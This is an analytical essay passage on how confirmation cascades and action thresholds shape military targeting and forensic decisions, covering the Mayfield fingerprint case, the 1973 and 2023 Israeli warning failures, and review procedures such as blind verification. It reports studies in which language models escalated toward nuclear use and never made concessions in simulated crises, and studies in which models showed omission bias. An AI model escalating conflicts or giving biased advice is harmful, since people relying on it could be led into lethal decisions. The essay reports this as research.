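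In their other study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, on which the model was right 75 percent of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. When a model is right that often, a loss of only three percentage points on the questions it gets right would cancel a gain of nine points on the rest. A participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent, so a method of questioning the model is worth using for accuracy alone only if it does better than that.

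Giving people longer to think might help, but the evidence is mixed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people rejected wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. But among the pathologists, time pressure weakened false confirmation. People may also not use extra time when the advice agrees with them. Participants in the self-diagnosis experiment were not rushed, yet they took less than three seconds on average to settle on a diagnosis that the AI had just confirmed.

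## How belief turns into a decision to act

People in an experiment can settle on a diagnosis in three seconds because their answer has no consequences. If the commander in the warehouse case settles on "explosives", soldiers may break down a door, so he has to decide how sure he needs to be before acting. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The action threshold

The commander can raid a harmless warehouse, at a cost W, or wrongly hold back from one that holds explosives, at a cost H. Let p be the probability of explosives. If he raids, he pays W only when the building is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If he holds back, it is p × H. Raiding is the cheaper choice when

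(1 − p) × W < p × H

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + H)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than holding back. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so he doesn't have to assign a value to either.

Suppose a wrong raid would be four times as bad as wrongly holding back. The threshold for raiding is then 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. At the correct estimate of 31 percent he should wait, but at the inflated 97 percent he will raid. He crosses the threshold when he counts the AI tool's summary as new evidence, which raises his estimate from 64 percent to 88. By the time of the briefing, he thinks the expected harm of a raid is about 0.14 times H, the harm of wrongly holding back. The correct figure is about 2.8 times H, twenty times as much.

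Suppose an attack seems imminent, so that wrongly holding back looks three times as bad as a wrong raid. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ 4, or 25 percent, so even a 31 percent probability, reached without counting any evidence twice, is enough to justify a raid. About 69 in every 100 such raids would find nothing, but the commander would still be right to order them if he has correctly judged how bad each mistake would be.

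A mistaken raid can therefore result from an inflated belief or from a threshold that is too low, and these need different remedies. Tracing every report to its source would lower the belief from 97 percent to 31, but a commander whose threshold is 25 percent would still order the raid. Someone would have to ask him why delay would be so harmful, and who would suffer if the raid were a mistake.

The estimates of harm can be as poorly founded as the belief. Bruun and Bo, two researchers at a Stockholm peace institute, point out that a military AI system may fail to detect civilians whom its training data left out, such as people in wheelchairs. That error makes W look smaller than it is and so lowers the threshold without anyone noticing, even though the probability that a building is a target hasn't changed. In Kabul, the strike cell's belief that the courtyard was clear of civilians had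 the same effect.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that a system's designers and its operators may value the outcomes differently, and so may prefer different actions. Suppose designers set a tool to display a red warning at 25 percent because they fear missing a bomb. An operator who treats the warning as a reason to raid is then relying on the designers' threshold as well as their data.

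### Waiting for another look

The formula compares raiding with permanently holding back, but the commander can often check again before deciding. Suppose he can wait for a second sensor, as good as the first but with unrelated faults, and raid only if it also flags the building. The table uses the urgent case, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong raid and 3 to wrongly holding back.

| Choice at 31 percent | Expected cost |
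|---|---|
| Hold back for good | 0.92 |
| Raid now | 0.69 |
| Wait for the second sensor, then decide | 0.32 |

Waiting more than halves the expected loss because the second sensor can change his decision. A second flag would raise his estimate to 64 percent, well above the threshold of 25, and the absence of one would lower it to 10. In the less urgent case, with a threshold of 80 percent, this sensor would be useless because he would hold back whatever it showed.

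Waiting is also risky if the bomb-makers might use the explosives in the meantime. But in this example he should wait unless there is more than a 50 percent chance that they would do so, assuming the explosives exist. Many situations that people would call urgent don't reach that threshold.

A real deadline removes the option of waiting, so the simple threshold applies. But people can impose a deadline on themselves, as happened before the Minab strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) that faster decisions can endanger civilians if they leave no time for proper analysis.

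### A quotation and its source

Critics of military AI often go further and argue that operators lean towards acting. One much-quoted version is that they "typically privilege action over non-action in a time-sensitive human-machine configuration". This quote comes from the ICRC's blog and is not an ICRC finding.

The post is by a guest, Viveros Álvarez, a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI. She puts the words in quotation marks and says that they describe automation bias. The same words had appeared nine months earlier in Renic and Schwarz's *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023), an essay about an Israeli targeting system called Gospel. Renic and Schwarz assert the claim without naming a study that supports it, and add only that it has "likely proven true" in Gaza. The claim later gained a technical name and a more authoritative venue, but no new evidence.

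In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC warns that automation bias is stronger under pressure and that speed raises the risk of escalation. Automation bias is a tendency to defer to a machine, not a preference for action, so an operator with this bias should accept "do not strike" as readily as "strike". It leads to more strikes only if the machine's output consists of targets.

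### What might push people towards acting

Psychologists use the term "action bias" for a tendency to act when doing nothing would be at least as good. The best-known evidence comes from football, where Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) examined 286 penalty kicks and found that goalkeepers dived to one side about 94 percent of the time, although they stopped a larger share of shots when they stayed in the centre. This is suggestive, but the comparison rests on the few kicks for which keepers stayed put, and kickers would soon adapt if keepers did so more often. In *Making Sense of Action Bias in Higher Education* (2025), students explained why they had rushed to solve a problem. One said, "It's not right to just think and do nothing," and others didn't want to look incapable. Interviews like these can suggest why people act too soon, but they don't measure how often it happens.

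A system built to produce targets could have the same effect on people with no such tendency. Renic and Schwarz hold that with Gospel "target expansion, not refinement, is the point". In a longer article, *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they compare such systems to the US practice in Vietnam of measuring success by counting enemy dead. A medic who served there called this "a real incentivizing of death". The history is a reason to worry about rewards, but it doesn't test how software affects an operator's judgement. A rise in strikes wouldn't be enough evidence either, because if a system nominates ten times as many buildings and officers reject the same share as before, there will be ten times as many mistaken strikes without any change in how willing officers are to act. But in the one large experiment on the subject, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when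 the information came from software.

The options a system offers may also affect the decision. The ICRC's observations describe systems that merge many steps into one output, so the person can only approve or reject a proposed plan. These systems don't offer "look again", which was by far the best choice in the table above. A tool that ranks treatments for a doctor can also leave out "wait and re-examine". This concern is plausible and comes from expert interviews, but no experiment described here tests it directly.

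Adding gentler options may not be enough. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models could choose from about thirty actions, including eight ways of giving ground that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of the eight. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which they did in about 7 percent of their moves.

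Payne's games also give some evidence about deadlines. He scored each action on a scale that the models couldn't see, where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's most extreme action had a median score of 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. But Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 in both. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines also came with different stories. Some of the effect may also be rational, because a player who is losing on the final turn has nothing to gain by waiting.

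In people, time pressure has no consistent effect on risk-taking. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* reports that hurried participants chose the safe option more often when they stood to gain money and the risky one more often when they stood to lose it. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, hurried participants leaned towards the gamble when they stood to gain, but the effect could have been due to chance. Neither result transfers easily to a raid. A commander who fears an attack has no safe option, because he could lose whether he raids or waits.

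The evidence is better for escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a course of action because of what one has already invested in it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business students played executives who had to fund one of a company's two divisions. Some made the first choice, while others learned that a predecessor had made it. They then saw how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice. Both groups saw the same figures, so the difference must come from having made the choice. Some later experiments did not reproduce the effect.

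If the commander has told his superiors that he will raid at dawn and has moved his men into position, he may find it harder to call off the raid if he has doubts at midnight. The effort of moving the men is not a reason to go ahead. But Staw's students were sticking to their own decision, and people can stick to a decision to do nothing in the same way.

### Preferring to do nothing

A large body of research describes a bias in the opposite direction, omission bias, which is the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) summarises the usual explanation, which is that people see someone who acts as more responsible and more to blame for the result than someone who lets it happen.

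The classic example is vaccination, which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied in 1990. Suppose a disease will kill 10 children in 10,000, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5. A parent who refuses the vaccine treats a death caused by acting as at least twice as bad as a death caused by not acting. If the commander did the same in the urgent version of the warehouse case, he would double W, which would raise his threshold from 25 percent to 40, so he would hold back at 31 percent.

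This bias isn't universal either. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* allowed participants to make a selfish choice passively, by letting a 40-second timer run out. In the first two experiments, this made no detectable difference to how selfish they were. But the default option, which took effect if they did nothing, had a substantial influence.

For military software, the default may matter more than any general preference for acting or not acting. The ResQu paper distinguishes systems in which the operator must respond before anything happens from those in which the operator can stay passive. If a system attacks unless someone objects, doing nothing lets the attack proceed, so an operator with a strong omission bias would make that system more dangerous. The same bias would make a system safer if it had to wait for the operator's response before attacking.

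Language models have shown omission bias as well. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. In dilemmas where acting would break a moral rule but produce a better result overall, the models favoured inaction more than people did. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same, the second using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The bias probably comes from the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

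Most of the models also tended to answer "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call. If an AI advisor behaved like this, the briefing officer could get advice for or against a raid by rewording the question.

These results are a poor guide to a current targeting tool. They come from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all long since replaced. Huang (2026) adds that a yes-or-no question ties together the model's verdict, the word it uses and that word's position among the printed options. If the model answers a reversed question inconsistently, a researcher can't tell which of the three it was following. Huang's remedy is to vary them separately.

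The models in Cheung's dilemmas preferred to do nothing, while those in Payne's war games made no concessions. A change between model generations could explain the contrast, but the difference in tasks may explain it better. Cheung and colleagues asked what a person ought to do. Payne gave each model a country to lead and a rival to beat, and a concession counted as a setback. An advisor that is cautious in an ethics test may therefore be aggressive when its instructions describe a contest.

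### Two attacks that Israel did not expect

Confirmation cascades can also keep people from acting, which leads to failures of warning. Israel has suffered two of the best-known such failures, almost exactly fifty years apart.

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This assumption, which became known as "the conception", had a sound basis when analysts first adopted it, but President Sadat had since decided to go to war without those weapons. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal, analysts took this for an exercise. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise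 might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on. The day before the attack, military intelligence still rated war as improbable.

This case has most of the features of a cascade, though the seed hypothesis was "no war" rather than "explosives". Analysts fitted ambiguous evidence to what they already believed, and contrary reports did not reach leaders, who treated one agency's confident judgment as settled.

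The threshold for acting helps to explain why Israel's leaders held off calling up the reserves, which the analysts' confidence alone can't explain. Suppose a surprise attack would be fifty times as bad as calling up the reserves for nothing. The threshold would then be about 2 percent, and leaders would have reason to act even if analysts called an attack "improbable". But a country that called up its reserves at every 2 percent risk would do so constantly, and Israel's leaders had good reason to think that false alarms were expensive. In May 1973 the army had raised its readiness, at considerable cost, for a war that did not come. Military intelligence had predicted that there would be no war, so the episode also made the agency look more reliable.

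On the morning of 6 October, a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war would begin that day, and by then Israel's leaders largely believed it. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for permission to strike first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, partly because she feared that the United States would blame Israel for the war and withhold its help. She did approve a large call-up of reserves. She was equally sure of an attack in both decisions, but a needless call-up would have done far less harm than a needless air strike.

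On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. Israeli officials had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and preferred economic gains to a major war. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for the attack more than a year before it happened and had judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the concern. In the hours before the attack, officers saw unusual signs in Gaza, including newly activated Israeli SIM cards. They discussed the signs during the night but did not put the border on full alert. A few hours of higher alert would have been a small burden compared with what it might have prevented, so the threshold for ordering it should have been very low.

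These cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they can't show whether cascades more often end in action or inaction. Paralysis also has causes other than a fixed hypothesis. Emergency commanders sometimes keep deliberating without new information until it is too late to act.

### When to expect a tilt towards acting

This depends more on the content of the seed hypothesis than on a general preference for action, which explains little of it. As confidence grows, a hypothesis of "explosives" favours a raid, and one of "no war" favours staying at home. People in the chain are therefore most likely to lean towards acting when the hypothesis is a threat that they have the means to remove. This tendency should be stronger if their software proposes only targets, if the operation goes ahead unless someone objects, or if they have already promised it to their superiors. It should also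 be stronger when a mistake would harm people they can't see, while an attack they fail to stop would kill people on their own side.

Without those conditions, the same evidence may lead to no action. Suppose the 31 percent estimate goes to the town's mayor, who must decide whether to evacuate two hundred families from the streets around the warehouse. An evacuation would be far less dangerous than a raid, and leaving the families beside a bomb store could be far worse than evacuating them unnecessarily, so the threshold for evacuating should be low. But the families will stay unless the mayor gives an order, and everyone will know to blame the mayor if the warehouse turns out to hold only fertiliser. The mayor may well wait for more evidence, even though the commander is already preparing to raid.

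## Procedures that interrupt the chain

The commander and the mayor may both know that people cling to their first idea, but knowing this probably won't protect them. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls the belief that people can overcome bias by willpower an "illusion of control", and warns that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Organisations have therefore tried to change how people work. Some make analysts write down the alternatives, some hide earlier conclusions from later reviewers, and some assign someone to object.

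### A matrix of hypotheses

Heuer, the CIA veteran who wrote about mindsets, also devised the best-known of these procedures, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It is meant to stop analysts from gathering support for a favourite explanation. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, checking whether that item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

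After a night of drone surveillance, a matrix for the warehouse might look like this.

| Evidence | Explosives store | Fertiliser shop | Disused building |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor flags the building | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Two men load heavy sacks into a van | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| A farmer pays for a sack at dawn | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
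| Nobody guards the door overnight | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An analyst who suspected explosives would probably have counted the flag and the sacks as support. The first two rows show that both fit fertiliser just as well, so only the farmer and the unguarded door can help anyone choose between the two explanations. Heuer also tells analysts to ask how the conclusion would change if a crucial item turned out to be false. Before the Iraq war, asking that would have drawn attention to Curveball.

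But the matrix has no safeguard against double counting. If the analyst adds rows for the note, the AI summary and the briefing, the number of items against "disused building" rises from three to six, although four of the six come from one sensor reading. Critics of ACH have made the more general point that people who rate evidence one item at a time have little reason to think about how the items depend on one another. The matrix also has no place to record how common each explanation was to begin with.

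Controlled tests of ACH have been discouraging. In the MITRE experiment on the USS Iowa explosion, which Lehner and colleagues published in 2008, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. One possible reason is that the bias lay mainly in how much weight participants gave each piece of evidence, which a matrix of "consistent" and "inconsistent" ratings doesn't record.

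Whitesmith (2019) gave people an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. A third experiment randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not, on a task in which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported in 2018 that the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, then looked at how the same analysts had used their information, and found that the ACH group was less likely to take base rates into account. (The two papers describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as two failures.)

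ACH still has supporters, who hold that it encourages critical thinking, and official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend it. Supporters can also fairly reply that a short exercise with a calculable answer is unlike real analysis, in which people have to think of the hypotheses themselves and may work on them for months. Dhami et al. note that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others, as they did in this experiment, so ACH might have done better on a task whose hypotheses were similarly probable at the start. Heuer never promised that the method would produce correct answers, and he valued it partly because it leaves an audit trail, which lets a colleague see what the analyst considered and disagree with a particular entry.

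The matrix is worth keeping for its audit trail, especially if analysts add a column for the origin of each item. But based on these tests, a completed matrix is not a reason for a commander to trust an assessment more.

### Four examiners and one fingerprint

Most organisations rely on a simpler check, in which a second person reviews the first person's conclusion. The FBI required this in 2004, but the check failed in a case that changed thinking about review in forensic laboratories.

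In March of that year, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and circulated it through Interpol. An FBI computer searched the prints of more than 47 million people and produced 20 candidates, one of whom was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An examiner compared the prints and concluded that the Madrid print was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and their unit chief agreed. FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock, secretly searched his home and office, and arrested him on 6 May. He spent two weeks in custody. The print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

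In its 2006 review of the case, the Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, found that Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were unusually alike, with as many as ten features in similar positions. The size of the search made such a coincidence much more likely. If only one finger in 100 million resembled the Madrid print this closely by chance, an examiner who checked a single suspect would almost never meet one, but there would be about five among the 470 million fingers of 47 million people. A fingerprint specialist told the inspector general that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search. Software that scans a whole city for buildings that look like bomb stores will likewise pick out some of the harmless buildings that most resemble them.

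After noticing the resemblance, the FBI examiners reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print and "found" matching details in blurred parts of the Madrid one. The inspector general identified five such features that do not exist on Daoud's finger. None was among the seven features the first examiner had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. The upper left part of the Madrid print didn't fit Mayfield at all, and the examiners explained this as a separate touch, perhaps by another person. Each of their explanations was plausible alone, but they needed too many of them.

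On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, without finding out why, FBI examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident". By then they also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. Neither fact had influenced the original match, which the FBI laboratory made before it knew his religion. But the unit chief admitted that if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements, the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism.

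A panel of experts convened by the FBI thought that knowing the first examiner's decision had "tainted" the work of the second and third. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General was less sure that this knowledge had caused their error. The verifier had declined an interview and left no notes, and colleagues described him as someone who would not simply defer. The inspector general also gave weight to the fact that an outside expert, whom the court appointed in May, had reached the same wrong conclusion without any pressure from FBI colleagues.

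That last argument is weak. The court had asked the expert to review the FBI's identification, so he knew the FBI's answer too. He later recalled that after counting eight matching features, his "mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The unit chief said that his respect for the two examiners had biased him. Since taking over the unit in 2001, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the first examiners were careful because they knew someone would check, but a verifier who has never been known to disagree gives a commander or a judge very little reason to be more confident.

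*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which 169 fingerprint examiners worked alone. The non-matching pairs came from difficult comparisons produced by searches of the FBI database, so they included the kind of lookalike that misled the FBI. Examiners wrongly declared a match in only 0.1 percent of the relevant comparisons, and no two of them did so on the same pair. When researchers later gave examiners four of the pairs they had wrongly matched, without telling them, none repeated the mistake. With so few errors the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a second examiner who didn't know the first verdict would usually catch a false match. Daoud's and Mayfield's prints may have been similar enough to mislead even a second examiner working this way.

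### Hiding the first verdict

In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. The FBI adopted it after the Mayfield case, and *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes the procedure. A supervisor picks a second examiner from a different team, who is unlikely to have overheard anything, and hands over an unmarked photograph. The second examiner does not learn that a computer search produced the candidate. The laboratory also sends some prints for blind verification that the first examiner ruled out or could not decide on. Otherwise, receiving a print would reveal that the first examiner had found a match.

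The FBI did not use blind checks for every print. The inspector general had suggested including decoys in a small share of all verifications, but staff found realistic decoys difficult and slow to make. The laboratory settled on blind checks for cases that depend on a single print, where a false match is most dangerous, and for some other situations such as disputes. For other identifications, the verifier still knows the first result. Examiners told the inspector general that they now felt free to disagree, and all of those interviewed had disagreed with a colleague, or had a colleague disagree with them, at least a few times.

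In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification because it tends to reinforce errors while giving the appearance of a second opinion. They cite a study of real firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. The study is good evidence that people defer to a verdict they have seen, but it doesn't show that the blind examiners were right whenever they disagreed. Scurich and Albright say that researchers still need to find out how well blind verification works. In 2024 an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors tell a jury that a second examiner had verified a firearms match, because that examiner had known the first one's conclusion.

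A laboratory must also decide which conclusions to check. The FBI's ordinary verification covers only matches, but examiners in the 2012 test wrongly ruled out a true match in 7.5 percent of comparisons. According to Ulery and colleagues, a second independent examination would have contradicted 81 percent of these errors. Similarly, an intelligence service that reviewed only its warnings of attack would leave mistaken reassurances, like those of 1973 and 2023, unchecked.

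### The order in which people see things

Dror sees Mayfield's case as part of a wider problem. In what he calls a "bias cascade", one piece of irrelevant information influences several stages of an investigation. For example, a police officer tells the crime scene investigator that a death was a murder, and the pathologist hears the same thing before the autopsy. In a "bias snowball", each person who has been swayed also adds a new influence. An eyewitness might pick out a suspect, and a DNA examiner who knows this might read an unclear sample as a match. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the identification and the match.

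The snowball effect leads to double counting. The jury hears the eyewitness's account and then treats the DNA result as independent evidence, although the account influenced that result. This resembles a confirmation cascade, but Dror and colleagues are concerned with experts whose judgement is distorted, and a confirmation cascade can form without that distortion.

Dror's remedy is to control what information examiners receive and when. Examiners should not receive facts that have no bearing on their task, such as a suspect's criminal record, which reaches fingerprint examiners in more than 40 percent of requests. Relevant facts can also sway examiners, so the order in which they see them matters too. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The FBI now works this way. If an examiner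 later relies on a detail they hadn't marked at first, they must record it on a second photograph, so anyone can see which details they found only after seeing the suspect's print. In Mayfield's case, all five imaginary features would probably have been on the second photograph.

An intelligence service could do the same with pictures of a target. Before the Minab strike, it could have shown an analyst a recent, unlabelled image of the school and asked what the building was. An analyst who saw painted walls and a playground would not have been trying to fit them to a naval base. For the same reason, analysts could describe an image before seeing a classifier's yellow box on it. They could not do this for every image, because there are far too many and the classifier exists to sort them. The unlabelled check would have to wait until a building is on a list of possible targets.

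Keeping people apart carries a risk in intelligence that it may not carry in a laboratory, because an agency can also fail by not combining what its people know. Dror's scheme avoids this by having one person, such as a detective or a case manager, see everything and combine it, while the specialists see only part. That person can still be biased, and needs to know which reports influenced which. Dror's evidence mostly shows that context and order sway experts, which is a good reason to try sequential unmasking, but it doesn't measure how many errors the procedure prevents.

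### Two judgements and a tie-breaker

Blind review can also involve an AI system. Usually an AI gives advice and a person accepts or rejects it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

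If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. With people who are right 70 percent of the time and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the tree is right in 82.6 percent of cases, a little better than the AI alone. The second person is needed in 38 percent of cases.

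To test the idea, Berger and colleagues took ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Each dataset included judgements people had made with and without AI advice. The researchers paired the unaided judgements with the AI's to work out what the tree would have decided. The tree outperformed the AI-advised judgements in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

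The advantage came from how each method dealt with disagreement.

| When the AI contradicted the first person | Person with AI advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether the AI was right or wrong, while the second person had no view to defend. Since the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, the tree gained more than it lost, but when the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice.

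The tree was better at recognising positive cases in every data set, but better at clearing negative ones in only half of them, which is a serious limitation for a commander. In the warehouse case, a negative is a building without explosives. With the invented accuracies above, the tree would wrongly approve a raid on 17 percent of these buildings. If the commander raided only when the first person and the AI both said "explosives", he would raid 6 percent of them, but he would also miss 44 percent of the real stores. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

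The tree also gives no protection when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody calls in the second person. For example, fertiliser that misleads the AI may well mislead the analyst too. The tree also doesn't help much when people are bad at the task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, and the formula puts the tree's accuracy at only about 70 percent. This was also the task on which the tree sometimes did worse than advice with an explanation.

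Berger and colleagues reused old judgements rather than running a live trial. In a real office, the second person would know that they had been called because of a disagreement, and might guess who was on which side. Still, the basic step is easy, since the briefing officer would only have to write down a probability before opening the AI tool's summary. If the officer's estimate differs from the summary, the commander learns of a disagreement that would have stayed hidden if the officer had read the summary first.

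### Red teams and civilian-harm staff

Some organisations appoint people to argue against the prevailing view. After the Kabul strike, Lieutenant General Said recommended such a "red team" for urgent strikes in cities. This would address the strike cell's failure to raise any concerns. A red team member could have asked, for example, whose office the car kept visiting.

It is harder to say how well red teams work. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments after the failure of 1973. The unit still existed fifty years later, when Hamas attacked. One case can't show that such units are useless, because the attacks they help to prevent are hard to see. But there is a reason to expect that people will learn to ignore them. A red team that objects to everything would object whether or not the warehouse held explosives, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of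 1. It can change a careful commander's mind only by bringing him something specific, such as the name on the lease. To do that it needs time, access to the original evidence and permission to ask for more. (An AI system could take the same role, with some of the same difficulties.)

Civilian-harm specialists have the more definite job of finding out who lives and works around a target. The day after Said presented his findings, CIVIC (2021) complained that investigators had found the same failings in US strikes in five countries, and called on the Pentagon to issue its overdue instruction on civilian harm. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan created a centre to study past mistakes and advise commanders, placed specialists in the commands that run operations, and called for measures against misidentifying targets, including some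 to counter cognitive bias. The Pentagon issued the instruction in December 2023.

Much of this had gone by the time of the Minab strike. The staff cuts that Bloomberg reported suggest that the plan's main safeguard barely existed when the war with Iran began. Even a full team might have missed the school among so many targets on the first day, but its job was to find places like a school near a naval base.

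### Rules for weapons but not for advice

One argument for binding rules is that the staff could be lost again even if a future administration rebuilt it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and partly autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to a belief that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person gives the final order. They consider this belief mistaken because the software has already shaped the decision before that person sees it.

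They want the Pentagon to extend the directive. Under the extended directive, a named individual would be accountable for each attack in which AI helped choose the target. People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, lawyers would review the systems, and the software would keep logs and readable records of its reasoning. They also call for more testing, Pentagon standards for buying such systems, and training for their users.

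The gap is real, but only in one directive. The law of war binds a commander whatever software produced the target. It is harder to say whether the proposed rules would have made a difference. Several reviews had failed to correct the Minab school's label, and one more of the same kind would probably have failed too. A rule would help more if it specified what the reviewer must check, such as a recent image, the date of the record and the number of separate sources behind it.

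Records of an AI's reasoning deserve similar caution. They would help an investigator after a strike, but beforehand they might reassure people too much, because the language models that stopped too early on the blood-cancer cases usually wrote reasoning that seemed high quality. A reviewer would learn more from a log of what the system searched for and what it never opened.

### What checking costs

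The usual objection to these procedures is that they take too long. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, an hour of independent review for each would take about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. That is about twice the size of the targeting cell that used Maven in exercises, but a small fraction of the 2,000 people such a cell needed in 2003. Commanders could use some of the labor the software saves to check its output. Fixed sites are the easiest place to start, because delay does the least harm there.

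Expert time is scarcer than other staff time. In Berger and colleagues' data, between about a fifth and a half of cases went to a second person under the tree. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most experienced people, who would then see only the disputed cases. The FBI made a similar choice when it reserved blind verification for single prints. Both arrangements can miss shared mistakes in cases that everyone finds easy, because those cases don't get a second look. A service could address this with modest extra work by also sending the second person a random sample of agreed cases.

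Routine is a greater threat than expense, because a check that has stopped working looks the same from outside as one that works. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, as Dror notes, and a reviewer may see hundreds of correct labels for each wrong one. If the reviewer approves 95 percent of correct labels and 20 percent of wrong ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If boredom raises the approval rate for wrong labels to 90 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and an approval is then almost no evidence that a label is correct.

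Planted errors are the most direct way to tell these two reviewers apart. A supervisor who slipped in 50 wrong labels over a year would know whether the reviewer had caught 40 of them or 5. The FBI's experience suggests that good planted errors are hard to make. A targeting staff, unlike a fingerprint laboratory, would also have to make certain that no planted target could ever reach a weapon.

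## What an AI advisor should do as commitment grows

A human reviewer usually sees a target near the end of the chain, but an AI advisor can step in while the belief is still forming. In the warehouse case, the briefing officer may consult it hours before the commander decides. An objection then would only require the officer to rewrite a sentence, while by dawn it could mean calling off an operation. So an advisor should take minor steps early and routinely, and save disruptive ones for when an operator is about to act on a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

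### While the belief is forming

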